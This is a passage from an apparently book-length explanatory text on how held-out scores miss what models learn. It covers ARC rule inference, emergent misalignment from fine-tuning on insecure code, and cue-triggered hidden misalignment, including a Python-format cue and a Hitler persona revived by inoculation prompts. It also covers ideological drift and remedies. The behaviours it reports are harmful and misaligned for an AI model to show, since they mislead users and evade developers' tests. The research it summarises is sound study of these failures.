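$$v(\phi)=\frac1\tau\cdot\frac{\phi\cdot SS^{\mathsf T}\phi_g}{\phi_g\cdot SS^{\mathsf T}\phi_g},$$

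where $\tau$ is a fitted constant. With Brown and Young's fitted numbers, about 67% of the value of a red cross comes from its shape and 33% from its colour. For a red diamond, shape provides only 44% and colour 56%. The formula thus reproduces the difference between the two agents.

Brown and Young tested the model by measuring how far its predicted probabilities were from the agents' actual choices, where a loss of 0 is a perfect match. On training histories left out of the fit, the average loss was 0.153, compared with 0.368 for treating all three outcomes as equally likely. Ignoring everything before the last stage of training gave a loss of 0.207, so the earlier stage mattered. Ignoring the order of the stages gave 0.155, so order made little difference on average, although it could matter a great deal for particular pairs of goals. When Brown and Young fitted the model to agents with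 one stage of training and used it to predict the preferences of agents with two, the loss rose to 0.185, about half that of uniform guessing.

The researchers also report that the model identified the preferred object in 87.7% or 79.0% of cases, depending on how they treated episodes in which the agent reached neither object. Those figures come from the data used to fit the model and leave out near-ties, so the loss on unseen histories is better evidence. The experiments used one network design in one kind of maze, with a single run for each agent. The researchers built the objects from a known list of colours and shapes. Nobody has such a list for a weld photograph, and without one it's hard to see how to write down $\phi$.

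### Puzzles with a few demonstrations

Unlike a maze agent, a language model can be asked to state its rule. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, used this to study puzzles in the format of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, with no written instructions. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

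Beger and colleagues used ConceptARC, a simpler collection of 480 tasks that covers 16 concepts, such as inside and outside or above and below. They tested OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main setting, the models read each grid as rows of digits, with one digit for each colour, and had to return a finished grid and the rule in words. The researchers classed a rule as intended if it matched the designers' rule, unintended if it worked on the demonstrations but missed the designers' concept, and incorrect if it didn't work on the demonstrations.

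By the usual measure, o3 did slightly better than people. With medium reasoning, it produced the correct grid for 77.1% of tasks, or 75.6% when it could also run code, compared with 73% for people. o3 looks weaker when judged by its rules. The table covers only correct grids, from the setting with code.

| Solver | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclassifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
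| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 19% of Claude's and 7% of people's.

### Removing the top and bottom objects

In one task, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects and leave the rest. Claude produced this rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the digit for their colour, and remove the first two. This worked on every demonstration but gave the wrong grid on the test. The rule from o3 was to remove all the smallest objects, which didn't fit the demonstrations.

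A simplified example shows how Gemini's rule could fit the demonstrations. Suppose a demonstration has three shapes of equal size, with colours 1, 3 and 2 from top to bottom. The intended rule removes the top and bottom shapes, and Gemini's removes the two shapes with the lowest digits, so both leave colour 3. If the test grid has colours 4, 1 and 3, the intended rule leaves colour 1 and Gemini's leaves colour 4. The digits are arbitrary names for colours, so a different numbering could have made Gemini's rule fail on the demonstrations or succeed on the test.

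In another task, the solver had to return the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent colours and return the one with the second-lowest digit, or if only one colour was least frequent, to return that. This rule fitted the demonstrations and happened to give the right answer on the test, so a score based on the grid alone counted it as a success.

The published percentages suggest that a single test grid exposed a little under half of the unintended rules. o3's output was correct about 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule, and about 55% of the time when it stated an unintended rule that fitted the demonstrations. More test grids would expose more of these rules, but not necessarily all of them. For example, to find the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping ones, Claude looked for the colour that filled the smallest share of its surrounding rectangle.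 This worked on all the test grids for that task, but it would fail on a similar stack in which the bottom shape filled most of its rectangle.

Beger and colleagues also tested the reliance on digits directly. They replaced the ten digits in the original ARC puzzles with symbols such as "?" and "&" and gave both versions to a newer model, GPT-5.2. Its accuracy fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. They suggest the model had overfitted to the digits in training. This is plausible, but rows of unusual symbols may also be harder for a language model to process. Shuffling which digit stands for which colour would be a cleaner test because the notation would stay familiar.

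### How far to trust the stated rules

A model's stated rule might not be the one it used to draw the grid. Beger and colleagues found that the stated rule matched the grid in 92% to 98% of the text-based answers they could assess. This makes the rules useful evidence, although a model could have produced the grid another way and then described it accurately. Classifying the rules also required judgement. When four people independently classified 192 rules, each pair agreed on about 85% of them on average.

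The answers also varied between runs. On 48 test cases that each model attempted three times, a model's three rules fell in the same class in only about 55% of cases, although the overall percentages stayed stable. The rule about colour digits is therefore one example of Gemini's answers, and Gemini might well have given a different rule on a second attempt.

The comparison with people is less secure. The human data came from an earlier study that recorded rules only for correct grids, and about 19% of those rules were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of them were unintended or incorrect, the human figure would rise from 7% to 26%, close to o3's 27% and above Claude's 19%. People also saw the puzzles as coloured pictures, so they had no digits to sort. Nobody has tested whether people given rows of digits would find the same shortcuts. The models tested were from 2025, and later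 models may produce a different mix of rules.

### The right rule and the wrong grid

The score can also understate a model's ability. When Beger and colleagues showed the models pictures instead of digits, accuracy dropped sharply. In the setting with code, every model stated the intended rule more often than it drew the right grid.

| Model, given pictures | Right grid | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|
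| o3 | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8% | 23.5% |

Many of the failures came from misreading the picture. The models got the size of the grid wrong, placed objects slightly off, or confused the colour codes. Gemini made such an error in 77% of the answers that the researchers could assess. It inferred the intended rule in nearly a quarter of the tasks, but someone who looked only at the grids it produced would conclude that it could hardly ever infer a rule. This matters to engineers who want to improve such a model, because more practice with rules won't correct errors in reading the picture.

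### Five uses of one rule

A person who has understood a rule can usually do more with it than solve the next example. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, built a test on this idea. For each ARC puzzle, they used one program that generates new examples and another that checks whether a pair of grids follows the designated rule. After seeing the demonstrations, a model had to use the rule in five ways, each in a fresh conversation:

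- write a program that applies the rule, which the researchers ran on about 300 examples;
- judge which of five pairs of grids follow the rule, with all five verdicts correct;
- make up a new pair that follows it;
- repair a pair that breaks it;
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

The researchers tested five models on 400 public ARC puzzles and 50 new ones they made by hand. In the table, "lowest single use" is the model's lowest score on any one of the five uses, and "if unrelated" is the score it would get on all five if success on each use were independent of success on the others. All figures are percentages.

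| Model | Output grid | Lowest single use | If unrelated | All five | New puzzles: output grid | New puzzles: all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1 | 75.9 | 40.0 | 58.2 | 45 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 66.8 | 30.2 | 37.6 | 64 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2 | 73.6 | 34.0 | 46.6 | 31 | 6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9 | 42.4 | 8.1 | 20.6 | 24 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4 | 63.5 | 20.1 | 38.6 | 17 | 2 |

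On the public puzzles, the scores fell by 25 to 52 points between the output grid and all five uses. Some of that fall is arithmetic. A solver who succeeds at each of five unrelated tests 90% of the time will pass all five only $0.9^5\approx59\%$ of the time. The researchers' independence baseline, in the "if unrelated" column, applies the same calculation to each model's five scores:

$$P(\text{all five})=p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\,p_5 .$$

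Every model scored 7 to 19 points above its baseline, so the drop in score when all five uses are required is not by itself evidence that the models were unusually inconsistent. If a model either had a rule completely or lacked it completely, it would pass the same puzzles on every use, and its score on all five would equal its score on each. A model's score on all five cannot exceed its lowest score on a single use. The actual results lie between that limit and the baseline, with Claude's about a fifth of the way up from the baseline and Gemini's about half. The models may have beaten the baseline only because some puzzles are easier than others in every respect.

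The models passed all five uses on 1% to 8% of the new puzzles, again more than if their successes were unrelated, which would give below 2% for every model. The scores are low mainly because each use was hard on its own. The best model wrote a correct program for only 25% of the new puzzles. The output scores also fell, from 63–89% on the public puzzles to 17–64%. The new puzzles were probably harder, and the models had probably seen some of the public ones in training. The researchers kept only puzzles that at least one colleague could solve, but they didn't measure how often people would pass all five uses, so there is no human score for comparison.

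Beger and colleagues also tested whether trying different uses finds more failures than repeating one use. They took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five uses. Testing each use once found a failure in 25.5% of trials, while testing one use five times found one in 20.2%. Without the task of making up new examples, the rates were 15.0% and 14.4%, so this is weak evidence that variety helps. A single pass was also unreliable. When given ten new sets of questions for each of those 20 puzzles, GPT-5.4 failed at least one set on 15 of them.

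The most informative cases are those where a model had written a program that worked on the puzzle's own examples. The researchers report that when such a model gave a wrong answer elsewhere, its program agreed with that answer only 21% of the time on the public puzzles. A correct program has to disagree with a wrong answer, so a low figure is almost guaranteed, although the researchers treat it as evidence of inconsistency. The frequency of wrong answers is a better measure. According to the published counts, models with a working program misjudged 7% of the pairs, failed to make up a valid new example 16% of the time, and failed to work backwards 10% of the time. On the new puzzles, these figures were 19%, 40% and 30%, from far fewer cases. So, as with the pictures, the models could often state a rule that they couldn't reliably use.

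### When the demonstrations allow several rules

Beger and colleagues don't call the unintended rules in ConceptARC incorrect, since they fit everything the solver saw. People's answers support treating the designers' rule as the intended one. At least one person stated it in 476 of the 480 tasks, and it accounted for 91% of the human rules that came with a correct grid and that the researchers could classify.

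The agreement may depend on how people saw the puzzles. Colours in a picture have no natural order, but a solver who sees them only as digits can't tell that the digits' order is meaningless. The designers could add a demonstration in which sorting by digit fails, or state that the digits are only names. If they did neither, the examples would not rule out "sort by colour code", even though it would be a poor guess about what people mean.

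The demonstrations also leave open how far a rule extends. In one ARC puzzle, each row of a three-by-three grid has a single grey cell, and its position determines the colour of the whole row. One existing program generates new examples only on three-by-three grids, while another allows wider grids and divides each row into three regions. Both are consistent with the demonstrations, but few people would infer the second rule from them. When the PotARCin researchers scored the models' programs on the broader examples, accuracy fell to about 3%. They used the narrower examples for their main results because the models would otherwise have seemed to have learned almost nothing.

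The same ambiguity affects judging pairs. The models accepted wrong pairs most often when people had made the errors, and on the new puzzles they accepted between 47% and 71% of these pairs. People often make such errors by applying a related but different rule. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that some of the pairs they marked as wrong may follow another rule that also fits the demonstrations.

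A rule can reasonably be called intended if its author chose it before the test and other people, given the same demonstrations in the same form, infer it independently. If they disagree, as the factory's engineers might about a faint surface mark, the author has to add an example or state the rule. Brown and Young never decided whether an agent trained on red crosses should prefer a blue cross or a red ring, so neither choice is a mistake.

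## Experiments with language models fine-tuned on narrow examples

Unlike an agent trained only on mazes, a language model can answer questions on almost any subject before fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. A firm that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand programming tasks wants it to write code like the examples and, usually without saying so, to answer everything else as before. The intended behaviour therefore includes answers about medicine, politics and family quarrels, although every example is about code. Fine-tuning adjusts the same parameters that produce those answers, so they can change even when the model behaves exactly as intended on held-out programming tasks.

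Researchers call inputs on the topic of the fine-tuning examples in-domain, and inputs on other topics out-of-domain.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In *Emergent misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues reported the best-known case. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on requests for Python code paired with answers that contained security flaws. The users in these examples didn't ask for flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that the fine-tuned model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming, although its training data contained nothing of the kind.

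Betley and colleagues asked the model eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and had another language model grade the answers. The grader judged about 20% of them misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley's team had picked these questions because they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. This is the fairer estimate of how common the behaviour was, because picking questions that way inflates the rate, just as picking the best of many validation scores overstates performance.

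Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One contained the same requests with secure code as the answers. The other kept the flawed code, but users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither control produced broad misalignment in the original tests. Since the second contained the same answers as the insecure dataset, flawed code alone can't explain the effect. They suggested that the answers look malicious unless the request gives an innocent reason for the flaws.

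At least two rules, "put flaws in code" and "act against the user", fit the insecure examples. Both lead to the same behaviour on every programming task in the set, so held-out tasks can't show which one the model learned. Training on the teaching examples doesn't always avoid misalignment, however. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of openly available models in which the teaching version raised misalignment above the original model's level, though by less than the insecure version.

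### The task comes first and the misalignment later

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 openly available models with up to 671 billion parameters. They gave each model 240 unfinished sentences to complete, and another language model graded the endings. When the sentence was about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, a copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 fine-tuned on secure code had the speaker end the friendship, while a copy fine-tuned on insecure code had the speaker threaten the betrayer with a gun. Since both copies were fine-tuned, comparing them controls for any harm that fine-tuning causes regardless of the training data.

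The effect appeared in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 other models showed it in both training runs. Three more showed it in one run. The two models that showed it in both runs had over 200 billion parameters, and larger models tended to show larger effects. But with so few very large models, it is hard to separate size from other differences between the models.

The researchers also saved copies of each model during training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93% of its skill at writing insecure code by step 8 of 40 and showed no detectable misalignment, but by the end it was clearly misaligned. A held-out coding score would have shown only a small improvement between these two copies, even though they behave very differently on other topics.

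In five of the seven runs with the effect, the last copy without detectable misalignment kept at least 90% of the coding skill. Stopping early is therefore a remedy that loses little of that skill. However, misalignment counted as undetectable when the difference from the secure copy was not statistically significant, so a smaller effect may already have been present. Choosing the stopping point this way also requires testing out-of-domain behaviour, which a firm that looks only at its coding score won't have done.

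### A line from one topic to another

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) tried to predict out-of-domain behaviour from in-domain behaviour. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: two versions of Qwen2.5, and one each of Llama-3, OLMo-3 and Falcon Mamba. Some learned to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports. Others learned to be sycophantic about law or medicine, agreeing with whatever the user believes. The researchers varied the size of the training steps on all five models, and the amount of data and length of training on one.

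They then asked each model questions on its training topic and on others, such as cooking, cybersecurity and home repairs. Another language model judged whether each answer showed the trait. Write $p_{\text{in}}$ for the share of in-domain answers that did and $p_{\text{out}}$ for the share on one other topic. For each pair of topics, the results lay close to

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}})\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}),$$

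which is the straight line on the probit scale that Miller and colleagues found for accuracy. The intercept $\alpha$ gives the out-of-domain rate when the in-domain rate is 50%, and the slope $\beta$ gives how fast one rises with the other.

Suppose the intercept is −0.5, the slope is 0.6, and a model gives unsafe answers to 80% of medical questions. The probit of 80% is about 0.84. Multiplying by 0.6 and subtracting 0.5 gives roughly 0, which is the probit of 50%. The model should therefore give unsafe answers to about half of the questions on the other topic, even though none of its training examples covered it.

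The line accounted for at least 90% of the variation ($R^2\ge0.9$) in all 14 pairs of topics in the main analysis, with all five models pooled. Part of this good fit is unsurprising because the largest training steps were a million times the size of the smallest. The runs therefore ranged from models that had learned almost nothing to models that had learned the trait thoroughly, and both rates naturally rise between those extremes. It is more surprising that models from different families follow nearly the same line.

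To test whether a developer could use the line on a new model, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted it to four models and used it to predict the fifth. The median $R^2$ was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice. It was negative in 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, meaning the left-out model's own average would have been a better guess. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both traits, so a predicted rate of 50% could easily turn out to be 40% or 60%. A developer can fit the line only if someone has already measured the relevant trait on the relevant topic in other models.

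The rates also depend heavily on the judge. Mukherjee and colleagues had a second judge apply Betley and colleagues' criteria to about 547,000 of the same answers. The first judge rated 25.4% of them unsafe and the second 4.3%. The relation was close to a straight line with either judge, but a developer can't fit the line with one judge and apply it to rates from another. Different criteria may also partly explain why unsafe behaviour spread in all five of these fairly small models, while Schreiber and Goldstein found no consistent effect below 200 billion parameters. The training data differed too, and training on bad medical advice seems to make unsafe behaviour spread more readily than training on insecure code.

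### Training only the later layers

Engineers often limit overfitting by restricting how far training can change a model, for example with weight decay or with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the original ones. Neither method changed the line much. In Qwen2.5-14B, its slope for any one pair of topics varied by at most 0.13 across the settings tested. Stronger restrictions reduced unsafe advice on other topics mainly because the model learned less in-domain.

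The choice of which layers to train made more difference. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, between 28 and 64 in these models. Training only the first three layers on medical advice gave a slope of 0.63 for home repairs, while training only the last three gave 0.37. Training the later layers gave a shallower slope in all ten pairs of topics for unsafe advice.

A shallower slope doesn't always mean a lower rate of unsafe advice. The table shows the out-of-domain rates for two invented lines, both with an intercept of −0.5.

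| In-domain rate | Slope 0.6 | Slope 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 23% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 80% | 50% | 40% |
| 95% | 69% | 50% |

The shallower line helps only after the model has learned the trait well, and the experiments showed a similar pattern. Mukherjee and colleagues compared pairs of runs with nearly equal in-domain rates, training the first layers in one run and the last layers in the other. Training the last layers gave a lower out-of-domain rate than training the first layers, by a median of 2 points across all pairs and 28 points across pairs where both in-domain rates were at least 50%.

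The choice of layers made little difference for sycophancy. A model that was sycophantic about law was about equally sycophantic about finance, whichever layers the researchers had trained. The method can also limit generalisation that a developer would want. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, updating only the later layers again gave shallower lines for questions from other sources and in other languages.

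### Misalignment that appears only with a cue

Dubiński and colleagues examined remedies that seemed to work and found that some had hidden the misalignment. In one experiment they trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20% were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless and without fish. The model's answers to the usual questions showed no misalignment. When they changed a question about boredom on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

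They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, and in another experiment trained on the conversations after the code. They then asked the eight questions with and without an instruction, like one in a programming task, to format the answer as a Python string. The last row of the table shows the version in which users ask for insecure code for teaching.

| Model and training data | Cue added to the question | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
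|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | Python format | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code | Python format | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | Python format | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code | Python format | below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 conversations | Python format | near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching | class material | near 0% | 7.1% |

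For GPT-4o, reducing the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% barely lowered the rate of misaligned answers with the cue. Training on ordinary conversations afterwards worked much better, leaving about one misaligned answer in 240. The result for teaching examples was not reproduced in GPT-4o, which gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the class-material cue.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes the model's general behaviour and also produces a change tied to features of the training context. With mixed data, the second change could remain without the first. Training discourages acting badly everywhere, because a model that did so would do poorly on the ordinary conversations, but a model that acts badly only when a request looks like programming fits both parts of the data. This model also does well on held-out examples from the same mixture, so they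 would not reveal the problem.

The remaining misbehaviour is still broader than the training task. With the Python cue, the model writes flawed code and also gives harmful answers to questions about life in general. Developers who know which of their data are suspect can easily test for this by asking unrelated questions in the format of those data. If they don't know, they are unlikely to guess the cue. A cue only has to resemble the training data to work, even if it has nothing to do with whether the model can recognise a test.

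### Political shifts from defensible answers

Insecure code is visibly bad, but Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned models on answers that a reviewer might well approve. One dataset paired 200 economics questions with factually defensible, academic answers that leaned right, and another paired the same questions with answers that leaned left. GPT-4.1's answers shifted in the same political direction as its training data on topics such as criminal justice and the environment, and to a lesser extent on holidays and food. Its score on a test of school mathematics stayed within one point of its score before fine-tuning.

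More practical datasets had similar effects. Fifty answers about hiring and workplace conflict, written in the style of a human-resources consultant, shifted the model to the left about 90% as far as the left-leaning economics answers did. Graham and colleagues confirmed the general pattern with multiple-choice questions, which need no judge. The shifts were much smaller in Gemma-3, an openly available model from Google.

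They propose that the model picks up a hidden ideological identity from the examples and applies it elsewhere. Their tests of extreme views only partly fit this explanation. After right-leaning training, the average extremity score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on questions designed to elicit far-right views, but it also rose from 0.11 to 0.31 on questions designed to elicit far-left ones. Many of these questions pushed the model towards an extreme answer, so fine-tuning may have made it easier to push, in addition to changing its politics.

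The right generalisation is harder to identify here than with insecure code. Someone who writes only right-leaning economics answers may well hold conservative views on crime, so extending the pattern is a reasonable guess about the author. But a bank that wants a consistent house style for questions about portfolios presumably doesn't want the model to make that guess. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a similar case, in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to give 19th-century names for birds and it began to act in general as if it were from the 19th century. Including a few modern answers on other topics in the training examples would have ruled out that generalisation.

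### Predicting side effects before training

A developer would prefer to learn about such shifts before fine-tuning. To preview them, Graham and colleagues put five of the training examples into the original model's instructions and asked it about other topics. This usually showed the direction of the shift but understated its size, and sometimes missed a shift that fine-tuning later produced. With the insecure-code examples, the preview showed no broad misalignment. The researchers consider this correct behaviour for a prompt, which can't override a model's safety training, but a developer who relied on the preview as a warning would have wrongly concluded that the examples were safe to train on.

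Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, worked with the model's internal numbers, called activations. They ran each training example through the original model and averaged the activations at the end of the examples, layer by layer. Then they asked a test question and added a multiple of this average to the activations at each layer $l$:

$$\tilde a^{(l)}=a^{(l)}+\alpha\,h^{(l)}.$$

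Here $a^{(l)}$ is the ordinary activation, $h^{(l)}$ is the average from the training data, and $\alpha$ is a chosen strength. The model's altered answers are the forecast, and the model's parameters stay the same. The test data were examples that could make a model favour a particular animal, place or leader, although people and language models had screened them for any visible connection to that favourite. The table gives the percentage of Qwen3-14B's answers that named the favourite.

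| Favourite | Original model | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The forecast was close for pandas and the UK. For Reagan, the direction was right, but the forecast missed nearly all of the change. For New York, the direction was wrong, probably because fine-tuning on ordinary data also reduced that answer, to 0.8%. A method based only on the data's content can't predict a change that almost any fine-tuning would cause.

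Wang and colleagues also tried a range of strengths $\alpha$ and reported the best result. If they chose the strength by comparing forecasts with the known outcome, the method would do worse for a developer who has to choose $\alpha$ in advance. The method needs about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning, so it may still be useful for deciding which datasets to examine more closely.

### When people want the behaviour to spread

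The tendency of narrow training to affect a model's behaviour on other topics also makes fine-tuning useful. Mukherjee and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Joshi and colleagues in which fine-tuning on true answers improved accuracy on topics outside the training data. *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned to estimate unknown quantities in sports problems also made smaller errors on healthcare problems. Both results are desirable, but a held-out score on the training topic reveals them no better than it reveals emergent misalignment.

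Some researchers deliberately try to make a value generalise. For *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) created about 3,000 synthetic documents, such as institutional reports, that associate being a helpful AI system with concern for animals. The documents never told the model that it ought to care. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on them as ordinary text and compared it with a model trained on questions and compassionate answers. On 26 new questions about animal welfare, the model trained on documents scored 77% and the other scored 40%. The researchers also report that the first model's compassion extended to people, whom the documents did not discuss.

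The comparison favours the documents in several ways. The first model learned from about 5.1 million tokens of relevant text and the second from 0.19 million. The researchers developed the test questions alongside their experiments, so the questions are partly a validation set. The language model that graded the answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, had also written the documents, so it may have favoured answers that used its own phrasing.

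The effect may not last either. The paper's abstract states that the advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated fine-tuning, although its list of contributions describes the values as surviving such training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh cite another study, by Tice and colleagues, in which documents portraying AI systems as well behaved improved models' behaviour, and the improvement persisted through later training. However, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* notes that narrow fine-tuning on bad examples still produced emergent misalignment in all four of Tice and colleagues' data conditions, including the best-behaved one.

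### Inoculation prompting

Training examples may contain both a trait that developers want and one that they don't. The most widely discussed method for teaching only the first is inoculation prompting, which names the unwanted trait in the instructions during training. For the insecure code, each example might begin with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Developers remove the instruction after training.

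The method works because gradient descent changes a model's parameters less when the model already gives the target output a high probability. An instruction to be malicious makes flawed code more likely from the start, so training on the examples changes the model's general behaviour less. According to Dubiński and colleagues, researchers at Anthropic reported that the method cut emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in a realistic training setting, and the company has begun to use it for its Claude models.

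Inoculation leaves a connection between the instruction and the trait. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by mixing 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 harmless questions whose answers match Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, and were all written in the same unusual format. When asked for its name in that format, a model trained without inoculation identified itself as Hitler 31% of the time. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost eliminated this when the test included no instruction, but the rate rose to nearly 100% when the test included the same instruction. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the Hitler identity back too, although it means the opposite. Another inoculation prompt left a much narrower trigger, so the size of the problem depends on the prompt's wording.

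Anthropic's result may have been better partly because its model learned from its own outputs and wrote out its reasoning. In Dubiński and colleagues' smaller experiments, training GPT-4.1 on its own wrong answers to trivia questions, instead of another model's, reduced misalignment under the original instruction from 21.6% to 11.6%. Training DeepSeek-V3.1 on answers from a model that reasoned first, with the reasoning included, reduced it from 18.4% to 3.1%. When the researchers removed the reasoning and kept only the final answers, the rate still fell to 6.3%, so the reasoning text explains only a small part of the improvement.

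### Alternatives to an inoculation prompt

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replaced the instruction with a removable set of parameters. They first trained this adapter on examples of the unwanted trait alone. With it attached and frozen, they trained a second adapter on the mixed examples, then kept only the second. This works even for behaviour that no instruction can produce. In one test, the examples demonstrated writing French in a cipher the model didn't know. With the first adapter attached during training, the model learned French without reliably learning the cipher, while inoculation prompting failed to prevent it from learning the cipher.

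Riché and colleagues also measured how much of the wanted trait a model still learns under each remedy. A training run that teaches nothing prevents all misalignment, so it would rank first on a test of the unwanted trait alone. The experiments therefore paired a wanted trait with an unwanted one, such as answering in French and giving harmful advice, and measured both on new topics. A penalty for departing from the original model did worst overall when both traits were considered. The simplest adapter suppressed the unwanted trait strongly and left fewer and weaker triggers than inoculation prompting, but the model also learned less of the wanted trait. Other versions of the adapter kept more of the wanted trait but left more triggers. The confidence intervals over the nine experiments were wide, so the ranking could change.

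Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, left the harmful training unchanged and added another round of fine-tuning before or after it, and the order mattered a great deal. Training GPT-4.1 on unpopular tastes in art raised its average misalignment score from 0.03 to 0.49. Fine-tuning it afterwards on 2,000 examples of correct financial advice, correct medical advice, general knowledge, or recognising its own writing lowered the score to between 0.05 and 0.08 in each case. None of the tests used for these scores imitated the training questions about taste, so they could have missed misalignment that appears only when a prompt resembles those questions.

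The same lessons were less reliable when given before the harmful training. In Qwen2.5-32B, training first on correct financial and medical advice worsened the later effect of training on risky financial advice. Training the model to recognise its own writing was the only lesson that never made the effect of harmful training substantially worse in any setting. Tagade and colleagues also mixed a model's descriptions of itself into the harmful data and added an inoculation prompt. The combination worked better than either method alone and left less misalignment under instructions similar to the inoculation prompt, but they tried it on only one model and one dataset.

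## Audits of coding tests and records of deployed systems

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the rule or planted the errors themselves. Finding out how held-out scores mislead in ordinary practice requires rechecking the tests that people already rely on, or comparing a system's scores with its later behaviour.

Programmers have long used examples as a specification. A software test runs a program on one input and compares the result with the expected one. A collection of such tests, or test suite, specifies what the program should do on those inputs but not on others, as the 5,000 photographs do for welds. Any tests hidden from whoever writes the program are a held-out set.

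### Repairs that pass every visible test

*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) examined two tools that repair faulty programs automatically. The tools delete code or copy it from elsewhere in the same program, run the tests, and stop when a version passes them all. Like AlphaEvolve, they search for candidates that do well on a fixed scorer, but they generate those candidates much more crudely.

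The researchers used 778 faulty programs that students on an introductory course had submitted for six small exercises, such as finding the median of three numbers. Each exercise had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the exercise description, and the researchers generated the other, mostly with software, to run every branch of a model solution. When the repair tools worked from the instructor's tests, the median repair passed all of those tests but only 75% of the hidden tests in the other suite.

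This can happen with only six to nine visible tests per exercise. For example, if the median is the second number listed in every visible test for the median exercise, a program that returns the second number will pass them all.

Repairs based on more of the instructor's tests did better on the hidden tests. When Smith and colleagues swapped the two suites, so that the tools worked from the software-generated tests, the repairs generalised much worse. Programs that already passed most of their tests were more likely to lose correct behaviour in a repair than to gain it. The students also overfitted when they fixed their own programs, and did no better than the tools. The programs were tiny and the tools are now old, so the 75% figure can't be used to judge current systems.

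### Two ways for a test to be wrong

Developers of language models have mostly measured coding ability with SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark whose tasks come from 12 public Python projects. Users of these projects report problems in posts called issues. A developer proposes a change to the code, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the program. In each SWE-bench task, a model receives an issue and the code as it was before the fix. Hidden tests check whether the model's change solves the problem and everything else still works. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

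A test can reject correct code or accept incorrect code. Suppose a share $a$ of a model's solutions is correct, and the tests reject a share $\rho^-$ of the correct ones and accept a share $\rho^+$ of the incorrect ones. The expected score is

$$s=(1-\rho^-)\,a+\rho^+(1-a).$$

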